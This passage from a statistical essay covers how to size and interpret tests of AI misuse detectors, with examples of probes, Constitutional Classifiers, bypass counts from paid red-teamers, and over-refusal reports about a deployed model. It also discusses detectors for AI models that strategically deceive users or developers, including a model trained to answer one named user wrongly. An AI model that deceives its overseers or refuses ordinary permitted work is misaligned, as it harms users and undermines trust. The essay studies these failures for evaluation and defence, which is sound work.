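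These standard errors assume the prompts are independent, which they aren't. Even so, chance could explain Qwen3Guard's drop only if Young's 145 new prompts carried about as much information as three independent ones.

Selection doesn't explain the falls either. Picking the best of ten equally good guard models would inflate its measured accuracy on 1,300 prompts by about one percentage point. Mishra and colleagues reported results for all 38 of their methods. In Fomin's study, the official test sets provided a direct check for selection because their prompts were new but came from familiar datasets, and the AUROC did not fall on them. Testing another 100,000 prompts from those datasets would have made the 0.997 estimate more precise but would not have revealed the fall to 0.912.

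But a small re-test can easily miss a drop like this. With 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts, the difference between 0.997 and 0.912 would be only about two standard errors.

Chance and selection matter much more for a modest signal measured on a few dozen prompts. In the earlier example of a signal with a true AUROC of 0.70, selection alone caused an average fall of 0.14 on new prompts from the same source, which is more than the whole gap Fomin measured for Llama-3.1-8B. Small pilots can mislead even when the prompts are difficult. If teams drew 20 prompts per class from the reworded set of Mishra and colleagues, Latent Guard's AUROC would be between about 0.45 and 0.79 in 95% of pilots, and a team that got 0.79 might well publish it.

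### The missing record of repeated pilots

The best evidence on how often small samples mislead detector researchers would come from repeating pilot studies with more prompts of the same kind. There appears to be no systematic record of such repeats comparable to the Open Science Collaboration's hundred replications in psychology, and even single published cases are hard to find. Researchers therefore have to infer the size of the problem from statistical theory and from other fields.

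*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal based on how uncertain a language model is about the next token, estimated at each layer as the model reads a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this uncertainty dropped from one token to the next more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. Counting these drops gave an average AUROC of 0.941 for both models, across three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of ordinary harmless ones. The average fell to about 0.35 when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful requests.

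The study has some features of a risky pilot. Its plots show 100 prompts per class, and the researchers calculated 24 features at eight layers, or 192 combinations per model. They chose the layer for their main results because it did best on average across their three models. But if all 192 combinations were independent and no better than guessing, the best would have an average AUROC of about 0.61 with 100 prompts per class, far below 0.94. Chance can't explain the fall either, because its standard error would be about 0.04.

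The harmful datasets stayed the same, so the change of harmless prompts must have caused the drop. This is another case of distribution shift rather than a pilot result that failed in a larger sample. On one set of harmful prompts, the AUROC for Llama was 0.09, so reversing the detector's scores would have given 0.91. The signal evidently responds to something about how prompts are written that correlates positively with harm in some pairs of datasets and negatively in others.

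Nikolenko and colleagues present the drop as a diagnostic result, not a failure, since most real users send routine requests. This is reasonable for general traffic but less reassuring for cybersecurity, where legitimate work often looks much like an attack.

### Separating the causes

To separate the causes, a team can freeze the detector, with its threshold and all other settings, and test it twice. A same-source test uses fresh prompts collected in the same way as the pilot's, and a new-source test uses prompts that somebody else collected in a different way. If the AUROC is $P$ in the pilot, $F$ in the same-source test and $N$ in the new-source test, the total fall splits into two parts:

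$$P - N = (P - F) + (F - N).$$

Selection can contribute only to $P - F$, and distribution shift only to $F - N$. Chance error affects both, but its size is easy to calculate. Memorising the pilot's prompts during training, as some guard models may have done, would also increase $P - F$.

Take the earlier example of a pilot with 30 prompts per class and an AUROC of 0.92, followed by a result of 0.80 elsewhere. Suppose the later tests use 200 prompts per class. Two detectors could produce the same overall fall for different reasons:

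| | Pilot | Same-source test | New-source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Detector B | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

For detector A, the fall of 0.02 on fresh prompts is well within chance error. The further fall of 0.10 is 3.7 standard errors, so distribution shift is the main problem, and the team should look for shortcuts and train on more varied data. For detector B, the fall of 0.11 on fresh prompts is 2.6 standard errors, which points to selection. Its accuracy was probably never as high as 0.92, so more varied training data would not recover the difference. The same-source test was needed to tell the two detectors' problems apart.

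It makes sense to run the same-source test first because it usually takes less work, and a detector that fails it may not be worth testing further. The team should set aside or write the fresh prompts before it looks at the pilot's scores. Otherwise it may unconsciously favor prompts that suit the detector.

In the new-source test, it helps to change one class at a time. Combining new harmful prompts with the old harmless ones shows whether the detector misses unfamiliar attacks, and doing the reverse shows whether it flags unfamiliar but legitimate work. Matched cases like Kale and Vishwanath's can then narrow down which shortcut is responsible. One new source is seldom enough, since detection rates can differ widely between sources. Fomin's probe had a detection rate of 99% on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, but 43% on HarmBench.

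## Detectors in deployed systems

A deployed detector reads every request that users send, and almost all of those requests are harmless. The share of its flags that are correct, known as precision, therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. For a base rate $\pi$, a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, it is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 90 of them:

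| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Catching all 100 harmful requests would only raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful from 0.9% to 1.0%, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 8%.

A pilot study with 30 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Even if the detector flags none of the prompts, the rule of three implies that its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

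The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real base rate of misuse. The harm from low precision also depends on what happens after a flag. A developer can tolerate thousands of false alarms per million requests if each one only triggers a second check, but not if each one suspends an account.

### Scoring detectors at low false-alarm rates

This arithmetic is why Cunningham and colleagues ignored false-alarm rates above 10% in their 2025 study of cheap monitors for biological weapons requests. They also put the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If $D(f)$ is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of $f$, their measure amounts to the average

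$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} D(f)\,\frac{df}{f}.$$

Suppose a new detector catches 90% of harmful prompts instead of 50% at every false-alarm rate below 1%, and is no better at higher rates. That would be a large improvement in practice, but ordinary AUROC would rise by only $0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.004$. The logarithmic version would rise by 0.20, because half of its range lies below 1%.

Reporting the detection rate at one low false-alarm rate is simpler, but the researchers found it too noisy. With 1,000 harmless prompts, for example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm, so one or two unusual prompts determine the threshold.

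Cunningham and colleagues took some of their harmless test prompts from OR-Bench, which has many harmless requests that look harmful, so they expected much lower false-alarm rates on typical traffic. Such a test is good for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how often any of them would interrupt ordinary users.

### Gemini's cyber-misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed public account of testing probes for deployment. They trained the probes on 3,175 prompts, chose thresholds using only short prompts, and tested on nine sets that each differed from the data used in those earlier steps. For instance, the ordinary short requests used to choose thresholds had nothing to do with coding, while those used for testing were all about coding.

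The table compares two of the researchers' probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job. The attention probe, an existing design, averages over all the tokens in a prompt, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as important. The selected probe, which the researchers used for their further experiments, calculates such averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Where a dataset size listed in the paper doesn't fit the error rates, the table uses the size that the error rates imply.

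| Test set | Prompts | Attention probe | Selected probe (95% interval) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 33,132 | 0.3% | 0.7% (0.6–0.8%) | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 812 | 0.0% | 1.2% (0.7–2.2%) | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests | 149 | 10.1% | 6.7% (4–12%) | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 61 | 3.3% | 11.5% (6–22%) | 19.7% |
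| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 431 | 10.0% | 8.6% (6–12%) | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | 259 | 35.9% | 26.3% (21–32%) | 13.5% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 231 | 87.9% | 3.0% (2–6%) | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 17,108 | 2.4% | 2.4% (2.2–2.6%) | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 431 | 43.4% | 42.5% (38–47%) | 20.7% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, except for the two largest sets, which use the normal approximation. The interval for known jailbreaks is too narrow because the researchers made all 17,108 prompts by altering fewer than 1,000 short attacks.

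The two probes perform too similarly on short attacks to tell apart, so a pilot study limited to short prompts would give no reason to avoid the attention probe. In long prompts, however, the attention probe missed 203 of 231 attacks. The researchers' ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they built the long attacks in a similar way. A harmful request of a few dozen tokens hardly affects an average taken across a prompt of that size.

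Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts. The more tokens a prompt has, the more likely it is that a harmless one will score high, just as trying more versions of a detector makes a lucky result more likely. One probe that used the highest score caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of ordinary long requests.

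A single summary figure can hide such failures. The researchers took a weighted average of all nine error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. This average was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the selected probe, a small difference given that one of them missed nearly nine in ten long attacks.

The researchers also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 candidate attacks for their long-prompt test set because those attacks used requests that appeared in the training data. Keeping them would have made the sample larger but the result less trustworthy.

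#### Choosing among 100 training runs

For each design, Kramár and colleagues used only the selection data to choose among probes trained from 100 random starting values (seeds). The test prompts were separate, so the test error is a fair estimate of the chosen probe's error, and that probe is also the one a developer would deploy.

In their results across ten designs, the seed with the best selection score had a test error that was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the typical seed's. The seed with the best test score was 2.1 points lower, so choosing the seed on the test data and reporting its score would have made the benefit of trying many seeds look nearly three times as large. Not all of the difference is luck, since some seeds may really suit the test data better. The researchers suggest that more representative selection data would help find them.

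They were less strict about other choices. They picked the design for further experiments after seeing the test results, and once changed the weighting of missed attacks because the original led to very high miss rates. Neither choice is likely to have inflated the results much, because the design they picked didn't have the lowest test error and the paper reports results for every design and both weightings.

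The researchers also tried about 2,500 new designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Because of the winner's curse, the winning designs improved less on the test data than their selection scores had suggested. The researchers believe a large early gain came from "climbing randomness". Testing each design with several random seeds reduced the problem.

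#### What the error bars cover

The paper's error bars for probes and for language models measure different things. A probe's bar shows how much its test error would vary if the researchers trained another 100 seeds and picked the best again. It doesn't include the variation that comes from which prompts are in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one fixed set of answers, so its bar includes only that variation. Overlap between the two kinds of bar is therefore a poor guide to which detector is better.

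The error bars are too wide to rank the best probes, even though they leave out the uncertainty from the test prompts. When the researchers resampled their seeds, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's best design only 51% of the time. It beat the attention probe more than 99% of the time. That second result strictly applies only to these test prompts, but the gap between the two probes on long attacks is far too large for a different sample of similar prompts to reverse it.

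At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, only about 1 in 80 of the selected probe's flags would be correct. This is one reason to use such a probe as a first stage. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either alone. The researchers tried many thresholds on the test data to plot this comparison, so the lowest error shown is slightly too low, and its error bars are again wide.

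### Measuring false alarms on real traffic

Developers can run a detector on live traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. This lets them measure false alarms far more precisely than any pilot study can, without labeling the requests. The detector's flags include both correct flags and false alarms, so when misuse is rare, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic flagged.

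*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system screens for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage, an activation probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent to it.

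If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, 18% of its flags would be correct. If only 1 in a million were harmful, which may be more realistic for weapons of this kind, about 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

The paper gives the length of the test but not the number of queries. A million queries would produce about 500 flags, which would give a 95% confidence interval for the flag rate of roughly 0.046% to 0.054%. The interval would be wider if a few users caused many of the flags, as a biologist asking similar questions all day might.

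An earlier figure came from a much smaller sample. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the original system on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.24 to 0.59), or about 19 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as a major improvement. Chance can't explain the difference, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one counts conversations, each of which may contain several queries. By the paper's other production figures, the new system refused somewhat less than the paper's own version of the older design (0.073%) and slightly more than two intermediate designs (0.038% and 0.036%). Its clearest advantage was that it needed only about an eighth as much computation as the more efficient intermediate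 design.

The researchers had set thresholds so that the older design and the first intermediate design would each flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The rate on public data was therefore the right order of magnitude, but it didn't show that one system would refuse nearly twice as much as the other.

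#### Reports from later in 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader safeguards. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That limit is a hundred times 0.05%, but the two figures use different units. If a session contains 50 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of sessions will have at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects and have the wide safety margin described earlier.

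These rates can change quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks one reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and the announcement doesn't report how much false alarms increased. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test using harmless exam questions, warns that its rates describe the classifier only at the time of testing, since Anthropic can retune it without changing the model.

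In August Anthropic instead loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5, which had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. A retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives no comparable figure for detection, saying only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut diversions by 85%, while letting more misuse through. Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which could well have made it more accurate, but the 85% figure alone can't confirm this.

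### Misuse that nobody sees

Staff can't measure a detection rate in the same way from production traffic. They can review the flags and count the correct ones, but the detection rate also depends on how many harmful requests the detector missed, and those are mixed in with all the other unflagged requests. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones, it misses only ten in a million requests. Staff who reviewed 10,000 random unflagged requests would have about a 10% chance of finding a missed one.

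Reviewing the unflagged requests with the highest scores is more efficient, but it won't find misuse that the detector scored low. A second detector can also help estimate the first one's detection rate. If staff confirm that 100 requests flagged by the second detector are harmful, and the first detector flagged 80 of them, the first detector's estimated detection rate is 80%. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes. Both might well miss a request disguised as routine work, so the estimate will probably be too high.

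Known cases of misuse are useful as realistic test prompts, but they too leave out the operations that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Published detection rates therefore still come from prompts that researchers or hired testers created. The harmful test prompts in the cheap-monitors study were about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 prompts from people paid to attack an earlier system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses about 7,000 exchanges from hired testers whose work was not used in training. This precaution is sensible because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

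Alfano and colleagues report that their cyber probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in AI agents' work, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. Language models labelled the passages, and a passage got a label only if every line of reasoning the labelling system rated plausible led to the same verdict. The 93.1% therefore excludes the most ambiguous passages, which are often the hardest part of detecting cyber misuse.

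Large numbers of attempts don't guarantee a precise estimate either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its four systems by how often paid testers found a serious way around them, meaning one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) |
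| First intermediate design | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) |
| Second intermediate design | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) |
| New system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) |

The new system had the lowest bypass rate of the four, and the paper describes its results as the strongest, but that rate is based on a single bypass. If the new system were no better than the older design, testers would still find at most one bypass in that many attempts about 15% of the time. The intervals are also calculated as if attempts were independent, but testers learn from their failures, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

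Finally, a detector can't catch misuse in traffic it doesn't scan. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on conversations through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so there was no record of flags to review in those 133 million exchanges.

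## How many prompts each claim needs

The number of prompts a test needs depends mostly on what the team wants to claim afterwards. The earlier error formulas give this number if the team fixes the margin and solves for the sample size. For a detection rate of $\theta$ and a margin of $m$ on either side at 95% confidence, the normal approximation gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{m^2}.$$

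At a detection rate of 90%, a margin of 5 points takes about 138 prompts. To show that two detectors differ, each tested on its own prompts, the usual target is 80% statistical power at the 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[\theta_1(1-\theta_1)+\theta_2(1-\theta_2)\right]}{(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2}.$$

With 1.96 alone, the study would detect a true gap only half the time. The extra 0.84 standard errors raise that to 80%.

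| Claim | Prompts needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Detection rate near 90%, margin of 10 points | 35 harmful |
| Detection rate near 90%, margin of 5 points | 138 harmful |
| The same, with ten prompts from each template and a correlation of 0.1 | 263 harmful |
| Detection rate near 90%, margin of 2 points | 865 harmful |
| False-alarm rate below 1%, no false alarms seen | 299 harmless |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1%, no false alarms seen | 2,995 harmless |
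| AUROC near 0.90, margin of 0.05 | 79 of each class |
| AUROC near 0.90, margin of 0.02 | 489 of each class |
| Detection rates of 90% and 70% differ | 59 harmful per detector |
| Detection rates of 80% and 70% differ | 290 harmful per detector |
| Detection rates of 90% and 85% differ | 683 harmful per detector |
| AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.90 differ (same prompts, correlation of 0.5) | 900 of each class |

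Every row except the third assumes independent prompts. If results from the same template were as correlated as those in Miller's maths benchmark (about 0.28), the number of prompts in the third row would rise to about 490, spread across 49 templates.

The prompt counts in the false-alarm rows are minimums, because they are enough only if the detector raises no false alarms. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% meets the claim of "below 1%", but it has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms on 299 harmless prompts. After one false alarm, the team needs 473 prompts in total to support the same claim, and after two it needs 628. To have an 80% chance of showing that this detector's rate is below 1%, the team needs about 1,900 prompts.

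Medical researchers have a simpler rule, which is that a test of a prediction model on new patients should include at least 100 who had the predicted outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman recommended this in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), after resampling a large dataset to see how sample size affected tests of six published models. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024), Riley, Snell and colleagues accept such rules as a starting point but prefer a calculation for each model, because precision depends on more than the number of cases. With 100 prompts per class, for example, the margin of error is 0.04 at an AUROC of 0.90 and 0.07 at an AUROC of 0.70.

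Riley and colleagues also advise calculating the sample size needed for each measure and using the largest. In their example of a model that predicts back pain, the four measures required 184, 235, 258 and 886 participants, so the study needed 886. Likewise, a detector team that wants to report a detection rate to within 5 percentage points and a false-alarm rate below 0.1% needs about 138 harmful prompts and at least 2,995 harmless ones.

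### Comparisons on the same prompts

Testing both detectors on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, the comparison of 90% with 85% takes about 480 shared prompts instead of 683 for each detector. This reduction disappears if the two make independent mistakes, as in an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review for radiologists. Comparing an accuracy of 95% with one of 90% takes 438 patients if both readers see the same X-rays, or 435 in each of two groups. The figure of 438 assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent. If the mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, about 310 shared patients would be enough.

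*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which most methods for calculating an interval from paired yes-or-no results became unreliable at small sample sizes. Its software uses the Bonett-Price interval for such data.

In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases it takes to show that one test has a higher AUROC than another with an AUROC of 0.80. A gap of 0.10 took 36 to 142 cases per class, and a gap of 0.02 took 909 to 3,709. The low end of each range is for continuous scores with a correlation of 0.8 between the tests, and the high end is for coarse ratings with a correlation of 0.3. Continuous scores needed 24% to 53% fewer cases than ratings in otherwise identical comparisons. A team that prompts a language model for a score from 1 to 5 therefore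 loses some precision that a finer scale might keep.

### How existing safety suites measure up

Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight public AI safety test suites. The audit concerns harmful outputs from models, not the accuracy of misuse detectors. Kaur assumed harm rates based on published estimates. In the main scenario, one model gives a harmful output on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%.

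| Suite | Prompts | Statistical power to detect the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test or 4,670 with a two-sided test. When Kaur instead assumed a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts to detect a halving of that rate.

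Only the number of prompts differs between suites in this calculation, so the table doesn't rank their quality. The suites also differ in purpose and format. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur notes that showing one model's harm rate is low takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to put a harm rate below 1% when no response is harmful, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A developer could also demand stronger evidence where mistakes are more serious. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and harm rates of 0.5% and 1% start out equally likely, Kaur's formula requires 915 harmless responses in a row to favour the lower rate.

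The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Showing that a new detector has halved the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would take 4,670 harmless prompts for each detector. Testing both detectors on the same prompts could cut this to about 1,600 at best, if the new detector never raised an alarm that the old one didn't.

### Why a pilot's result is a poor basis for planning

The formula for comparing detectors requires their true detection rates, which nobody knows before the study. Using rates from a pilot instead can make the study too small. Suppose the pilot suggests that a new detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and the old one 70%. The formula then gives 59 prompts per detector. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, a study of that size has only about 24% statistical power, and the team should have collected about 290 prompts per detector.

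If two detectors truly differ by 10 points and each is tested on 30 prompts, roughly one pilot in five will show a gap of 20 points or more.

A pilot can also make a good detector look not worth pursuing. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006) warns clinical researchers that if they use pilot results to choose a sample size, they will most likely abandon worthwhile studies and make the remaining ones too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call one cause of undersized studies "follow-up bias". Researchers go ahead only when the pilot suggests a feasible sample size, which happens mostly when the pilot has overestimated the effect. Their simulations show that this leaves main studies with too little statistical power even if every result gets published.

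Suppose the team can run at most 100 prompts per detector and drops the project if the formula gives a larger number. The project then continues only if the pilot shows a gap of at least about 16 points. If the true gap is 10 points, about 30% of pilots with 30 prompts per detector will show a gap that large. The team therefore abandons a better detector about 70% of the time, and when it goes ahead, the full study has at most 38% statistical power.

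Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, found that 84 of 580 registered political science studies took their expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study. They simulated pilots of 100 people for a small effect that a full study would need 2,008 people to detect. They report that 90% of the pilots gave a required sample between 12 and 7,109. Those figures seem to contain a scaling error, because the simulated effects vary four times as much as the paper's formula implies. With the correct scale, the range is about 150 to 135,000, so their conclusion that such estimates are useless still holds.

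They also show that some pilots add no information about the sample size needed. Suppose a team plans a full study only if the pilot is "promising but not significant", with a result between 1 and 2 standard errors above zero. The formula will then always give a sample size between about two and eight times the pilot's, a range the team could have worked out without running the pilot.

### Planning for a difference that matters

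Most of these researchers prefer instead to decide what difference would matter and plan a study that can detect it. In its guidance *Pilot Studies*, NCCIH, a US government centre that funds health research, tells researchers to ask patients, clinicians and policymakers what size of effect would matter to them. A developer could ask its engineers how much better a new detector must be for them to replace the old one. If they say 90% instead of 85%, the study needs 683 prompts per detector, or about 480 if both detectors are tested on the same prompts. A study of that size will probably miss a true gap of 2 points, but that gap wouldn't have changed the decision.

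*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a study of whether an added safety layer made chatbots better at escalating risky conversations. With no pilot data, the researchers chose the smallest effect they considered clinically meaningful, equivalent to a rise from 70% to about 79%, and calculated that they needed 197 conversations per model. By the usual formula for paired results, 197 is enough only if the results with and without the safety layer have a correlation of about 0.5, so choosing the effect in advance still leaves an assumption about the correlation.

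The required sample also grows quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often AI judges change their verdicts when the policy they apply changes, beyond the changes that occur when the same judge runs again. Detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 185 items, while detecting 3 points takes 477. Only one model in the study had a sample that large.

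If nobody can say what difference would matter, a team can plan from a lower bound on the pilot's effect instead of the estimate itself, as *Safeguard Power as a Protection Against Imprecise Power Estimates* proposes. The bound is usually the lower end of a 60% confidence interval. For a pilot that found 90% against 70% with 30 prompts per detector, the lower end is a gap of 11.6 points, which requires about 210 prompts per detector. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, a study of that size has 66% statistical power, much better than 24% but still below the target. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, points out that this method makes a plan more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. Even the lower bound may be too high if the team tried ten signals and took the best one forward.

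Pilots are still useful for estimating other quantities the formulas need, such as how strongly two detectors' results correlate, but thirty prompts may be too few even for that. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, simulated pilots for clinical trials and recommended 60 to 100 participants to estimate how often an event occurs. They also found that running a larger pilot was much more efficient than running a small one and enlarging the main study to compensate.

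### When a small study is enough

Large effects need fewer cases than these numbers suggest. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid carrying them out with software tools. With about 252 observations per model in each condition, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. Some of those observations were repeated runs of the same scenario, so the real limit was probably higher. But the differences it found between conditions were 21 to 57 points. When the researchers kept only one run of each scenario, about 84 observations per condition, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant.

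The objection doesn't help a team that wants to rank two good detectors or show that false alarms are rare, and a developer choosing a detector usually needs to do both.

Early tests also need to be small, or researchers would try fewer ideas. Thirty prompts can be enough to decide which ideas to drop. Suppose a team wants to keep signals that detect 90% of harmful prompts and drop those that detect 70%. It fixes each signal's threshold in advance, tests the signal on 30 harmful prompts and keeps it if it flags at least 24. A signal with a true detection rate of 90% passes 97% of the time, one with 70% passes 16% of the time, and one with 50% almost never passes. This test screens signals well, but the detection rates it produces are too uncertain to publish as estimates of accuracy.

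### Scarce and uncertain labels

For some kinds of harm, researchers can't collect hundreds of real examples. If only 30 exist, a detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and no calculation can reduce it. Researchers can still measure false alarms precisely, because harmless prompts are plentiful. Lakens considers limited resources a legitimate reason for a small sample, provided that researchers say so and limit their conclusions accordingly. He adds that a small dataset can be worth collecting if others are likely to combine it with more data later.

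In other cases examples are easy to produce but hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle for detectors meant to catch a model strategically misleading its users or developers. Such a label depends on what the model believes and intends, and they describe three ways of getting it wrong:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
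- The model may be playing a part. One test from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered like a novelist, describing its own posture and facial expression. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. When its instructions said that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually kept saying so even after the researchers told it to stop role-playing.

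Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. One is to label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This works for many current cases, but it labels all unstated deception as honest, so a detector that only recognises written plans would get a perfect score. Another is to train false beliefs into a model, but researchers then have to check whether the model really holds them, which is the original problem. Smith and colleagues conclude that these methods are valuable but seem insufficient alone. They claim that nobody can yet test deception detectors properly, not that the detectors fail.

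Misuse is easier to label because the label depends mostly on the request, not the model's beliefs, but labellers still make mistakes on ambiguous security requests. Suppose 10% of the prompts labelled harmful are really harmless, and the detector flags 90% of the truly harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. Its measured detection rate will be $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 81.5\%$. With 865 prompts the margin of error is under 3 points, so the team would be confident in a figure that is 8.5 points too low. Paying a second expert to check the labels would improve the estimate more than doubling the number of prompts.

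### Testing in stages

In a staged design, the team screens its signals on 30 prompts, then tests those that pass on a fresh set large enough for the final claim, using the size given in the table. Detectors cost little to run, so the design mainly saves prompts and expert labels. If no signal passes the screen, the team hasn't used any of the larger set. The team should report the second result for every signal that passes the screen, without pooling it with the first.

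*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched in stages for factors that influence language models' decisions but that the models don't mention. Its final stages had 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs, and the biases it found were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Even with samples this large, the 95% intervals for 17 of the 52 biases included zero.

A sequential design lets the team stop early if the answer is already clear, but the team has to set the stopping rules in advance. If it tests for significance halfway through and again at the end, using the ordinary 5% limit both times, its chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. The O'Brien-Fleming method, common in clinical trials, keeps the total at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end.

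Suppose a team plans for rates of 80% and 70%. It needs about 293 prompts per detector, only three more than without the early look. The study will stop halfway about 95% of the time if the true rates are 90% and 70%, and about 21% of the time if they are 80% and 70%. Otherwise it will continue to the full sample. Because the team doesn't have to guess beforehand which rates are true, Lakens suggests a sequential design when researchers are very unsure what effect to expect and can't name the smallest one that matters.

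Studies that stop early tend to overstate the gap between detectors because of the winner's curse. When the true gap is 10 points, the studies that stop halfway report an average of about 17. A team that stops early can choose the better detector with some confidence, but it should run the remaining prompts before publishing the size of the gap.

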